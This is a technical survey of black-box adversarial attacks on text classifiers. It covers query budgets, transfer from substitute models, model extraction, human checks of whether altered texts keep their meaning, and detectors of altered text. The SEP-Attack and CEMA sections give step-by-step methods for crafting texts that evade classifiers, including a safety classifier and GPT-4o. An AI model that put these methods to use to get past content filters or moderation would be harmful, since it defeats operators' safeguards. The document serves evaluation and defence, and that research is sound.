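A query budget is a limit per text, so it doesn't tell a defender how many queries a successful attack takes. Dividing the budget by the success rate gives an upper limit on that number. For PivotAttack against BERT, the limit is about 210 queries on MR and 1,030 on Yelp. For LBA with its smallest budgets, it is about 55 and 206. The LBA figures are much lower, but they count texts that a reader might reject, and a message that no longer makes sense is useless to a spammer. Anyone monitoring the service would also see the queries from failed attempts.

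A low perturbation rate can also mislead, because papers average it over successful texts only. In one test of OASIS on Yahoo questions, Chen and colleagues chose a chain by its success rate and ignored the number of changed words. On the new dataset, this chain succeeded on 27.3% of the texts and changed 3.4% of the words, compared with 56.5% and 4.4% for the normal version. The weaker chain had a lower perturbation rate because it succeeded mainly on easy texts, where a few changed words were enough.

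To compare two attacks fairly, a tester must set the same limits on changed words and similarity for both, then measure success at several query budgets. Chen and colleagues do this for budgets from 100 to 900 queries, and separately vary the limit on changed words from 3% to 12%. The right limit depends on how much change real readers of the text would accept. If a paper reports one budget and no limit on changes, a defender can't tell whether the attack found a weakness in the classifier or just rewrote the text.

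Query budgets are still shrinking as attackers use language models to rewrite texts. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) reports weaknesses in systems where the attacker got only ten yes-or-no answers per text.

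## Testing without querying the target: transfer from substitute models

An attacker who can't query the target has to rely on transfer. The attacker chooses or trains one or more substitute models, attacks them using their gradients or confidence scores, and sends the target only the finished text.

If an attack fools the substitute on 60% of texts, and 30% of those also fool the target, its overall success rate is 18%. The transfer rate is the 30%, so reporting it alone can make the attack look much more successful than it is.

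### Why some altered texts transfer and most don't

Classifiers trained on similar data tend to rely on similar words. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied 63 classifiers in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. In one example, a headline about storage and servers hurting HP's earnings, most of the networks they examined relied mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", and for most of them "depot" was the most damaging synonym for "Storage".

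Some of these shared tendencies come from accidental correlations in the training data. In one set of film reviews, "toilet" was associated with negative reviews and "bathroom" with positive ones. Any network trained on those reviews can learn this correlation, so swapping one word for the other may fool many networks.

Most texts altered to fool one model do not fool another. In *TF-Attack*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) used BERT-Attack to alter long film reviews against five models, then tested the altered reviews on other models. The reviews fooled the model they were made for 86% to 95% of the time, but other models only 9% to 27% of the time. Those made to fool BERT fooled an LSTM 19.4% of the time and LLaMA 8.7% of the time.

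Adversarial text can fail to transfer partly because models weigh words differently. In a sample sentence, BERT relied heavily on a few words, while LLaMA relied on all the words almost equally. The attack also keeps whichever edits lower the substitute's confidence and stops once the substitute's prediction changes, so the text may exploit a quirk of that one model.

Tokenizers, which split text into the units a network processes, matter even more. Yuan and colleagues first measured transfer between two training runs of the same network, then changed one feature at a time and measured the drop. For PWWS on AG News, changing the tokenizer reduced transfer by 28.6 percentage points, the architecture by 19.7, the word embeddings by 8.5 and the number of layers by 6.6. The order was the same for a genetic attack, but the largest drop was only 3 points.

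A network that takes whole words as input treats any word missing from its vocabulary as a generic unknown, so it may not distinguish "entrepot" from "storehouse". A network that takes characters or pieces of words as input can still use the spelling. An attack that works only because a word is missing from the substitute's vocabulary will probably fail against a target that can use the word's spelling.

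Transfer also differs by direction. Adversarial texts made on BERT-family models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time, but those made on LSTMs fooled BERT-family models only 19.0% of the time.

### HAWR: a list of replacements that works on many models

Yuan and colleagues used these shared weaknesses to build a list of word replacements, called HAWR (highly-transferable adversarial word replacement) rules. They combined six substitutes into an ensemble by averaging their raw scores. For each word $w$ in the training texts and each synonym $\hat w$, they measured how much the swap hurt the ensemble:

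$$h(y, w \to \hat w) = \text{average of } \Big[ g_y(x) - g_y(\hat x) + \sum_{z \neq y} \big( g_z(\hat x) - g_z(x) \big) \Big]$$

Here $g_z$ is the ensemble's score for class $z$, $\hat x$ is the text after the swap, and the average covers the training texts of class $y$ that contain $w$. A high value means the swap lowers the correct class's score and raises the others. The attacker alters a new text without running any model, by applying the matching rules with the highest values until the share of changed words reaches a limit.

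With a limit of 30%, HAWR succeeded on 69.0% of AG News texts across all 63 classifiers. PWWS succeeded on 69.1%, but needed an average of 176 queries per text. Against the BERT family, both succeeded on about 33%.

The 63 classifiers included the six in the ensemble, which a genetic algorithm had chosen for how well their adversarial texts transferred to the others. Yuan and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, with three models that were not used to make the rules. HAWR succeeded on 68% to 74% of the texts, almost the same rate as TextFooler achieved with about 24 queries.

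A limit of 30% of the words is generous, and some of the rules make clumsy substitutions. One altered news item refers to "Chairman Bush" instead of "President Bush".

### SEP-Attack: searching across several substitutes

HAWR uses the same rules for every text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, search for new replacements each time. To attack BERT, for example, they use four substitutes: ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. The attack works as follows:

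1. Generate random weightings of the substitutes and select four that differ strongly from one another.
2. For one weighting, delete each word in turn and measure the ensemble's confidence. Use the results to sample an order for replacing the words.
3. Replace words in that order, choosing the synonym that lowers confidence the most each time, until about 20% of the words have changed.
4. Restore original words until the text is back within a 15% limit. Each time, restore the word that leaves confidence lowest.
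5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times for each weighting, which gives about 40 candidates.
6. Rank the candidates by how likely they seem to transfer, and send the best ten to the target.

The attacker doesn't know which substitute most resembles the target, so the weightings in step 1 cover several possibilities. The attack prefers a set of weightings $E$ with a large determinant:

$$P(E) \propto \det(K_E), \qquad K = WW^{\mathsf T}$$

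Each row of $W$ is one weighting, and $K_E$ contains the entries of $K$ for the chosen set. With two substitutes, the similar weightings $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.8, 0.2)$ give a determinant of 0.01. The contrasting weightings $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$ give a determinant of 0.64, so the attack favours them.

The confidence score for a weighting $w$ is

$$\delta(x,y,w) = \sum_n w_n \Big( M_n(x,y) - \max_{y' \neq y} M_n(x,y') \Big)$$

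where $M_n(x,y)$ is the probability that substitute $n$ gives to class $y$. Suppose the first substitute rates a review 90% positive and the second rates it 60% positive, so their leads over "negative" are 0.8 and 0.2. The weighting $(0.9, 0.1)$ gives a confidence of 0.74, and $(0.1, 0.9)$ gives 0.26. In the first case the attack looks mainly for words that affect the first substitute, and in the second case for words that affect the second.

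Steps 3 and 4 deliberately replace too many words and then restore some of the originals. The initial ranking is unreliable because deleting a word alters the context of the others, and undoing the least useful replacements corrects some of the ranking's mistakes. In one 20-word restaurant review, three words were different in the final text. "Great" became "whopping", "next" became "follows" and "fake" became "fraudulent".

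In step 6, the attack makes small further changes to each candidate and checks whether the substitutes' confidence stays low. A candidate that works only with one exact wording is less likely to fool a different model. This check is very limited on short texts, because the attack tests only one variant of a 20-word review, compared with five of a 215-word review.

The table gives success rates against BERT. Ensemble is an earlier method that runs TextFooler on a group of substitutes. The last column shows the best result among six attacks that could query the target 100 times per text.

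| Dataset | Ensemble | HAWR | SEP-Attack | Best attack with 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 19.1% | 38.0% | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| AG News | 12.7% | 22.4% | 58.8% | 40.5% |
| Yelp | 27.5% | 42.7% | 93.0% | 45.9% |
| IMDB | 37.4% | 25.9% | 99.1% | 45.4% |

SEP-Attack succeeded on 64.1% of Yelp reviews against Alibaba's commercial classifier and 75.3% against Google's, compared with 9.8% and 18.6% for HAWR. Against three language models, including GPT-3.5, SEP-Attack succeeded on 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews and 32% to 42% of AG News texts.

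These rates count an attack as successful if any of the ten texts fools the target. If each text had an independent 20% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. The ten texts are similar, so their chances aren't independent, but the success rate for a single text could still be much lower than the rates in the table. Liu and colleagues allowed HAWR ten attempts too, but its fixed rules produce only one text for a given limit, so it may not have benefited from the other nine.

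The more elaborate parts of SEP-Attack add little. With random weightings, its success rate fell from 58.8% to 57.3% on AG News and from 93.0% to 89.7% on Yelp. Skipping the ranking in step 6 lowered the success rate by 0.4 points on AG News and, using the main table's 93.0% for the full attack, by 0.3 points on Yelp. The drop on Yelp appears to be 6.4 points in the paper's own comparison, but that comparison lists the full attack at 99.1%, which is the IMDB result in the main table.

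The paper also reports no similarity scores or human labels for the altered texts, so its success rates don't show how many of the texts kept their meaning.

### Building a substitute from the target's answers

In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), He, Lyu and colleagues built a substitute by sending the target classifier as many texts as its training set contained and training their own BERT on the answers. This took between 7,098 and 520,000 queries, which they estimated would cost $7 to $520 at Google's prices. They then used the substitute's gradients to decide which words to misspell. On AG News, 47.5% of the resulting texts fooled the target, but only 33.0% did when the target returned just labels.

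*Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes CEMA, an attack on systems that perform several tasks at once, such as labelling a text's sentiment and translating it into Chinese. CEMA needs only 100 queries to attack about 2,000 texts. It trains a substitute model to sort texts into two broad groups, rather than to copy any of these tasks, on the theory that moving a text from one group to the other will disrupt all the outputs.

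1. Send 100 texts to the target and collect every output for each.
2. Convert each text and its outputs into embeddings and join them into one long list of numbers. Use these lists to divide the texts into two clusters.
3. Train a substitute to predict a text's cluster. Train several more, each on a random 80% of the texts.
4. For each text to be attacked, run three existing attacks on the substitute, including HotFlip. Keep the results with a similarity score above 0.8.
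5. Send the result that changes the predictions of the most substitutes.

On SST5, a set of film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, CEMA changed 73.6% of one classifier's predictions. The best rival, HQA-Attack, changed 46.1% and used 64,864 queries in total, about 29 per text. CEMA also damaged translations more than the rival translation attacks in three of four tests.

CEMA generates its adversarial texts on substitute models, but it still queries the target. The count of 100 queries excludes sending the finished texts to the target. With those included, CEMA sends slightly more than one input per attacked text, still far fewer than competing attacks.

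On the same classifier, the success rate rose with the number of queries, from 38.4% with 10 to 73.6% with 100 and 87.6% with 2,000. In the main tests, the 100 texts used as queries came from the set that CEMA went on to attack. When Wang and colleagues instead took them from SST5 to attack a set of messages labelled by emotion, success fell from 80.8% to 66.4% on one classification task and from 65.4% to 36.0% on another.

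CEMA's substitutes may contribute less to its success than its results suggest. Against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, CEMA succeeded on 32% to 39% of texts. Deleting the last letter of 40% of the words, which requires no substitute or queries, succeeded on 14% to 18%. Wang and colleagues didn't report this comparison for the smaller classifiers, where CEMA's success rates were highest. SST5's five classes also make success easier, since a change from "positive" to "very positive" counts.

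### What the defender can still see

Private weights and strict query limits don't stop an attacker from working on a substitute model. With HAWR, the operator's log contains only the finished text, so the operator can't link it to earlier attempts. CEMA's 100 queries are ordinary, unaltered texts, which an attacker could spread over several accounts. SEP-Attack leaves more evidence if one sender submits all ten versions of a message.

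An operator can reduce transfer by using a model unlike the ones attackers are likely to have. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on AG News, adversarial texts crafted against word-level networks with randomly initialised embeddings fooled similar networks 45.7% of the time, but character-level networks only 21.4% of the time. Texts crafted against one character-level network fooled others 38.6% of the time, so the advantage shrinks if the attacker correctly guesses the type of model.

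The operator can also run HAWR on the training data to find accidental patterns, such as the one linking "bathroom" to positive reviews, and then add examples that break them.

### Running a fair transfer test

The result of a transfer test depends heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the target. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), a study of this problem, varies the source of the training data, the architecture and the balance of classes. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) keeps the classes balanced, which leaves four cases that also suit text classifiers:

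| Training data | Architecture | Attacker the test represents |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | knows which public dataset and model the operator used |
| Same | Different | knows the dataset but not the model |
| Different | Same | has guessed the model but not the data |
| Different | Different | knows only what the classifier does |

Many studies test only the first two cases. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) consider this unrealistic, because companies often discuss the models they use but rarely share their labelled data. In experiments on images, they varied the overlap between the two training sets from none to complete while keeping each set's size fixed. Attack success didn't rise steadily with the overlap, so testers can't use results from shared data to estimate how well an attack would work with separate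 data.

Even in the first case, the substitute needs its own training run, because an earlier saved version of the target, or a copy with a little extra training, shares so many of the target's accidental quirks that attacking it is close to attacking the target itself. Smaller similarities, such as model size, also matter. When He and colleagues attacked a standard-size BERT on AG News, 47.5% of texts transferred from a substitute of the same size and 37.2% from a larger one. Testing with a closely matched substitute is still useful if the operator started from a public model, because an attacker can download that model too.

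Testing with one substitute isn't enough, because chance affects the result. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, using each as a substitute against 100 targets. For untargeted attacks, the two substitutes gave matching results for how well an image would transfer in 80% of cases, but in only 27% when cases with no transfer were excluded.

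The tester should choose the substitutes and settings before seeing any results from the target, and report how often attacks succeed with one text each and with several. A control with random edits shows how much of this success comes from damaging the text in any way.

Attacks are usually tested only on texts that the target classifies correctly, and the same rule should apply to the substitutes, as in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026). Otherwise, the target's ordinary mistakes can make the transfer rate look too high or too low. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), attacks made on BERT and RoBERTa transferred to Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, on only 1.8% to 3.1% of online comments from the Jigsaw dataset. But Llama Guard had detected only about 6.5% of the toxic comments before the attack, because its categories don't cover ordinary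 rudeness. On a hate speech dataset that fitted those categories better, 31% to 42% of the attacks on toxic texts transferred.

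## Checking whether the altered text keeps its meaning

An attack's automatic checks can pass an edit that changes the text's true class, so some reported successes are texts the classifier labeled correctly.

An attack can easily change a text's true class. A good classifier is right about most texts, so changing the true class is one of the surest ways to change the prediction. Attacks also tend to start with the words that affect the classifier most, and in a review those are usually the words that express the opinion.

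### Label, meaning, grammar and suspicion

An edit can change the label that readers give a text, change its meaning, break its grammar, or make readers suspect tampering. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the last three with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, and replacing "compare" with "compares" breaks the grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" preserves both, but a reader may suspect that someone has altered the line.

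Changing a text's meaning often doesn't change its correct label. When GBDA altered a news item so that a "eurozone Union" was negotiating with Barcelona, the item became false but was still world news. An edit can also keep the meaning and change the correct label, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" in a task that sorts passages into modern and early modern English.

The attacker's purpose determines how much each kind of damage matters. A phishing email has to look genuine, while people who download a pirated document may not care that someone has altered it to get past a filter. A tester counting a classifier's mistakes needs the alterations, above all, to leave the correct label unchanged.

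### What the automatic checks compare

| Check | What it compares | An edit that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted word vectors | the old word and the new one | a synonym for the wrong sense of the word |
| Part of speech | the grammatical class of the two words | "good" to "bad" |
| Sentence-embedding cosine | the two texts, or the words around the edit | "sitting" to "standing" |
| Grammar checker | the new text and a set of rules | a correct sentence with the opposite meaning |
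| Perplexity | the new text and a language model's predictions | a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning |

Many replacements are bad even when they come from a synonym dictionary. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" for this sense of "recommend", and "urge" and "advocate" for another sense, as in a travel agent recommending against a trip. PWWS does not distinguish between these senses. It replaced about 26,600 words in AG News items, only 20% of them with a synonym for the right sense and 75% with a synonym for a different sense. These shares are approximate because a program identified the sense of each word, and such programs make mistakes.

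Chiang and Lee also looked at the 30 nearest neighbours of each replaced word among counter-fitted embeddings. On average, only 1.2 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms of the word in any of its senses. None were antonyms, which is what counter-fitting was designed to achieve, but about 27 were neither synonyms nor other forms of the same word. When the 30 candidates came from BERT's predictions for a hidden word, an average of only 0.4 were synonyms. Chiang and Lee count every word outside WordNet's lists as a bad replacement, which is too strict because a word can fit a sentence well without being a listed synonym.

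Checking the part of speech removes some of the worst candidate replacements, but it depends on a program that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler changed "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle", because "biking" can also be a noun.

The usual grammar checker is LanguageTool, an open-source program with thousands of handwritten rules, but Chiang and Lee found that it misses most wrong verb forms. Perplexity is calculated without the original text, so it can't show whether the meaning has changed. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tried to measure fluency with a version of BERT trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable, but it gave high ratings to strings of jumbled words. They switched to sentence probabilities from another language model, XLNet, and these agreed well with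 human ratings of fluency.

### How a high cosine can hide a reversed meaning

The similarity score is the only check in the table that compares the old and new texts as a whole, so attacks rely on it most to protect meaning. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, shows how it can fail. A classifier predicts with 99.8% confidence that "Two men are sitting down" follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". An attack then changes the first of these to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier predicts with 99.9% confidence that the two sentences contradict each other.

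The classifier labels both sentences correctly. But their cosine similarity is 0.93, so a test with a threshold of 0.9 would count the altered sentence as a successful attack. Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example because it fools the similarity model instead of the classifier.

The score stays high partly because three of the five words haven't changed and "sitting" and "standing" occur in similar contexts. In a long text, replacing one word changes the score even less. To counter this, TextFooler and BAE compare only the edited word and the seven words on each side.

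Jin and colleagues found that the share of changed words accounted for 94% of the variation in average similarity scores across their classification tests. They take this as a sign that both measures are useful. The result also suggests that, at least for averages, the similarity score adds little information beyond the share of changed words, which doesn't measure meaning.

Morris tested how often the similarity model is wrong by attacking it directly, replacing at least three words in each text with antonyms. He compared the results with an ordinary synonym attack on nine classifiers. At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. The standard sentence encoder also accepted fewer antonym texts, relative to synonym texts, than BERTScore, the measure GBDA uses to limit changes in meaning.

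Those results suggest that most published adversarial texts may be genuine, but they compare two different searches and don't give the share of an ordinary attack's successes that changed the meaning. To measure that share, researchers have to ask people whether the meaning changed.

### What readers made of TextFooler's texts

Jin and colleagues asked two native English speakers to judge 100 film-review sentences that TextFooler had altered to fool an LSTM and 100 sentence pairs that it had altered to fool BERT. The pairs came from SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The judges' labels for the original and altered texts agreed for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI pairs. The judges also rated each altered text as similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the averages were 0.91 for the film reviews and 0.86 for the SNLI pairs.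 On a five-point scale for grammar, the film reviews fell only from 4.22 to 4.01.

Morris and colleagues thought that asking people about similarity made attacks look better than they were, because people may call two sentences similar when they share most of their words. They instead asked crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk whether the changes "preserve the original meaning". Ten people rated each text from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 100 texts that had fooled the classifier for each combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an earlier genetic attack averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed.

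One sampled review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and the prediction went from negative to positive, which is arguably the correct label for the new sentence.

The researchers then used people's ratings to choose stricter limits. They raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for pairs of words and 0.98 for whole texts, and rejected any text in which LanguageTool found new errors. The table shows TextFooler's results against BERT before and after these changes.

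| Dataset | Average meaning rating | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the attacker has to preserve meaning and grammar. The numbers support this less strongly than they appear to, because a stricter filter also rejects good replacements. The limit on word pairs had the largest effect. Removing it raised success on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. The 10.6% is how often one greedy search found a text that passed these filters, and other meaning-preserving texts may exist. Under the same limits, the genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of the texts but needed 4,432 queries per text instead of 27.

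Some attacks did succeed within the strict limits. In one, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive, although the review was still clearly negative.

### Long reviews can lose a sentence and keep their label

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could do better than algorithms. They asked 43 people to alter 170 IMDB reviews by replacing single words while preserving the meaning and grammar. Participants saw how each change affected the classifier's confidence, and coloured highlighting showed them which words mattered most.

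The participants fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the reviews. A separate group then rated the sentiment of each text on a five-point scale, with three or four raters per text. By these ratings, only 58% of the successful human-made texts kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler, 86% for the genetic attack, and 82% for BAE. Most comparisons showed no significant difference in how natural the human-made and machine-made texts seemed.

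The paper emphasises that people needed only 10.9 queries on average to produce a successful adversarial text that kept its sentiment, compared with 515 for TextFooler. But that count leaves out the queries used to produce the coloured highlighting, about one per word, which add more than 200 for an average IMDB review.

TextFooler's 93% shows that an altered review can keep its label even when an edit reverses part of its meaning. In one case, the attack changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". The new phrase is praise on its own, but the rest of the review recommends the film as a cure for insomnia, and the raters still gave it the most negative score possible. A 20-word review has little other text to offset an edit, so a single edit is more likely to change its label.

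### A larger panel and nine attacks

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger study, with 378 participants and more than 3,000 texts. The texts were film and business reviews of at most 50 words, altered using nine attacks to fool DistilBERT. Participants first saw a mix of five altered and five original texts. They chose a label for each and judged whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw altered texts next to their originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 to 4.

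| Texts | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | not applicable |

BAE and CLARE aroused the least suspicion of the five attacks listed here but were the worst at preserving the label. Both take their replacements from a language model, which tends to produce words that fit the sentence. CLARE also changes very few words. Natural wording and a low perturbation rate are therefore poor evidence that an altered text has kept its label.

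Participants mislabelled 11.2% of the original texts too, so the attacks didn't cause every disagreement. With two classes, it is possible to estimate the share $k$ of altered texts that really kept their label. If readers recognise the true label with probability $r$ in any text, the share $a$ of altered texts to which they give the original label is

$$a = kr + (1-k)(1-r), \quad \text{so} \quad k = \frac{a-(1-r)}{2r-1}$$

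With $a = 0.719$ and $r = 0.888$, $k$ is about 0.78, so the attacks changed the true label of roughly 22% of the texts, rather than the 28% implied by the raw figure. For TextFooler, $k$ is about 0.96. Both estimates assume that every altered text has a definite label and is as easy to classify as an original. That assumption is generous to the attacks, because participants found altered texts less clear.

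TextFooler therefore preserves labels well in all three studies that measured them, but does poorly when people rate whether the meaning is preserved. The drop in success that Morris and colleagues measured applies to attackers who must preserve meaning, and it overstates the correction needed when only the label must stay the same.

The results on grammar are harder to use. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants who compared them with the originals reported new errors in 40.6%. Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that people found more errors in texts they believed a human had written, but this may come from a coding mistake. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors, and the results make more sense if the analysis counted "yes" as an error. For example, BERT-Attack has the lowest error rate when participants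 saw its texts alone and the highest when they also saw the originals, while CLARE shows the opposite pattern.

### LBA's success rate after a human check

Since those studies, label-only attacks have scored better on the automatic measures. Guo and colleagues compared LBA with four older attacks on BERT, using 100 queries per text on MR and 700 on IMDB. Ten volunteers then labelled 50 altered texts from each attack on each dataset. The label columns show how often the volunteers gave the original label.

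| Attack | MR words changed | MR similarity | MR label kept | IMDB words changed | IMDB similarity | IMDB label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 27.2% | 0.75 | 62.8% | 19.9% | 0.85 | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 16.9% | 0.84 | 66.0% | 10.0% | 0.94 | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 17.0% | 0.84 | 67.5% | 10.9% | 0.92 | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 16.2% | 0.85 | 65.2% | 14.0% | 0.90 | 88.3% |
| LBA | 12.4% | 0.87 | 70.4% | 3.9% | 0.98 | 90.6% |

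LBA noticeably improves the wording of altered text. In a review calling a film the best espionage picture in weeks, LBA changed only "best" to "preferable", while TextHoaxer's version begins "sorta manages to eloped the cuffed of its singly". Across the MR dataset, LBA's text had an average perplexity of 207, compared with 371 for HLBB.

On MR, volunteers' agreement with the original labels improved much less. LBA changed fewer than half as many words as HLBB, but volunteers gave its texts the original label only 7.6 percentage points more often. LBA's lead over LeapAttack was 2.9 points, which could easily be due to chance with 50 texts.

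LBA's reported success rate on MR was 93.6%. Counting only the texts that kept their label for readers gives

$$0.936 \times 0.704 \approx 0.66$$

On this estimate, LBA fooled BERT without changing the true label on about 66% of the texts, rather than 94%. On IMDB, the same correction lowers its success rate from 88.8% to about 80%. Both estimates depend on several assumptions.

- The calculation treats the 50 sampled texts as typical of all LBA's successes. With a sample this small, the 70.4% could be off by as much as 13 points either way.
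- It blames every disagreement on the attack. Guo and colleagues didn't ask the volunteers to label the original texts, so their ordinary error rate is unknown. If they were as accurate as Dyrmishi's participants, about 76% of the altered texts kept their label, and the corrected success rate is 71%.
- It uses an average over volunteers. An average of 70% could mean that everyone agreed on the original label for 70% of the texts, or that opinion split seven to three on every text. In the second case, the attack has mostly produced ambiguous reviews.

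Guo and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, this time with a baseline. With a budget of 50 queries per text, GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.2% of LBA's altered MR texts, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered texts. It rated only 38% of the altered texts as fully understandable, though this was the best result among the five attacks.

The earlier results showed that LBA can fool a model listed as GPT-4o by attacking it directly. Some texts made to fool BERT may fool GPT-4o too, so a changed label from GPT-4o doesn't prove that the true label changed. The volunteers' judgments are better evidence, even though there were only ten volunteers.

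On the other three datasets, GPT-4o gave the original label to altered texts almost as often as to unaltered ones: 87.4% against 89.4% for AG News, 94.7% against 98.4% for Yelp, and 91.9% against 93.3% for IMDB. AG News items are fairly short, but several words usually indicate the topic, so replacing a few seldom changes it. LBA seems to change the correct label mainly in short texts whose class depends on one or two words of opinion. Defenders of a filter for long reviews or news therefore can't dismiss LBA's results by arguing that the altered texts no longer fit their original labels.

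### How to run a sound human check

A tester can get a usable corrected success rate with the following procedure.

1. Fix the attack's query budget and limits before looking at any texts, then draw a random sample of its successes. With 200 texts, the sampling error is about 6 points either way.
2. Include the unaltered versions of the same texts as a baseline, but never show one reader both versions while asking for labels. A baseline from other texts can mislead, because the attack only covers texts that the classifier got right, and these may be easier than average for people too.
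3. Ask for the label before anything else. Xu and colleagues offered "positive", "negative" and "cannot tell", so that readers didn't have to guess about texts that no longer made sense.
4. Ask about meaning separately, with the two versions side by side, and define what counts as a change. In a trial run for *BERT is Robust!* (2021), many workers accepted "good" and "bad" as preserving meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added an explanatory note.
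5. Make the question strict enough for the claim. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), 349 people checked rewrites by human attackers and a language model. They judged whether each followed realistically from a summary of the original statement, a standard that a rewrite could meet while changing details missing from the summary.
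6. If people will see the texts in practice, ask whether each one looks altered, and report how often readers suspect the originals. In the test by Morris and colleagues, readers flagged 57.0% of TextFooler's film reviews and 18.6% of the real ones.
7. Screen the readers. Xu and colleagues began with a ten-question quiz, required 80% accuracy, and hid one control question on each later page. Pairs such as "sofa" and "couch", or "help" and "hindrance", make good controls for questions about meaning.
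8. Have several people read each text and use the majority label, counting ties and "cannot tell" as failures to preserve it. Single ratings are unreliable. When ten people rated meaning for Morris and colleagues, only about five of them chose the most common answer.
9. Multiply the attack's success rate by the share of altered texts that kept their label, and report the result both with and without the correction for readers' ordinary mistakes.

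Morris and colleagues paid six cents per rating in 2020. At that price, having ten people label 200 altered texts and their 200 originals would cost $240.

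## Detecting altered texts and suspicious query sequences

An operator can pay people to judge a sample of altered texts, but not to read every message that reaches a filter, so a detector screens messages automatically. It scores each message and flags those above a threshold as probably altered. Some detectors use a single text's wording or the classifier's response to it. Others compare each query with earlier ones, because most attacks send many near-copies of the same text.

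### Odd wording and rare words

The simplest detectors use a language model's perplexity as the score:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a model such as GPT-2 assigns to each word given the words before it. If every word in a 20-word review has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Suppose an attacker replaces one word with a clumsy one whose probability is 1 in 50,000. Ignoring the effect on the words that follow, the perplexity rises to about 71. In a 200-word review, the same replacement raises it only to about 52, so one odd word is much harder to detect in a long text.

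Attackers also tend to use rarer words than the ones they replace. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, studied PWWS attacks on long film reviews. The replaced words typically occurred about 1,000 times in the training data, and their replacements about 80 times. The researchers' detector, FGWS, tries to undo such changes:

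1. Find the words in the text that occur in the training data less often than a set limit.
2. Replace each one with its most common synonym or near neighbour, if that word is more common.
3. Run the classifier on both versions, and flag the text if confidence in the original prediction falls by more than a threshold.

In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the classifier rated it 56.3% negative. FGWS changed the two rare words back to "smart" and "sweet", which restored a rating of 99.9% positive. Confidence in "negative" fell by about 56 points, far more than the 5-point threshold used in later tests.

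With thresholds that flagged roughly 10% of unaltered texts, FGWS caught 76.4% of the successful PWWS attacks on long film reviews and 65.6% of those on film-review sentences. When the replacement is as common as the original word, FGWS has little frequency difference to detect. Mozes and colleagues restricted attacks to such replacements, which left fewer candidates and made the attacks much weaker, but they didn't test FGWS fully under this restriction.

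### Deleting words and checking internal features

Word-level differential reaction (WDR) deletes each word in turn and records how the classifier's raw scores change, as attackers do. If the wrong prediction depends on a few replaced words, deleting one of them tends to weaken that prediction. WDR sorts the changes by size and passes them to a second, smaller classifier, trained on known attacks to recognize the pattern of changes in altered texts.

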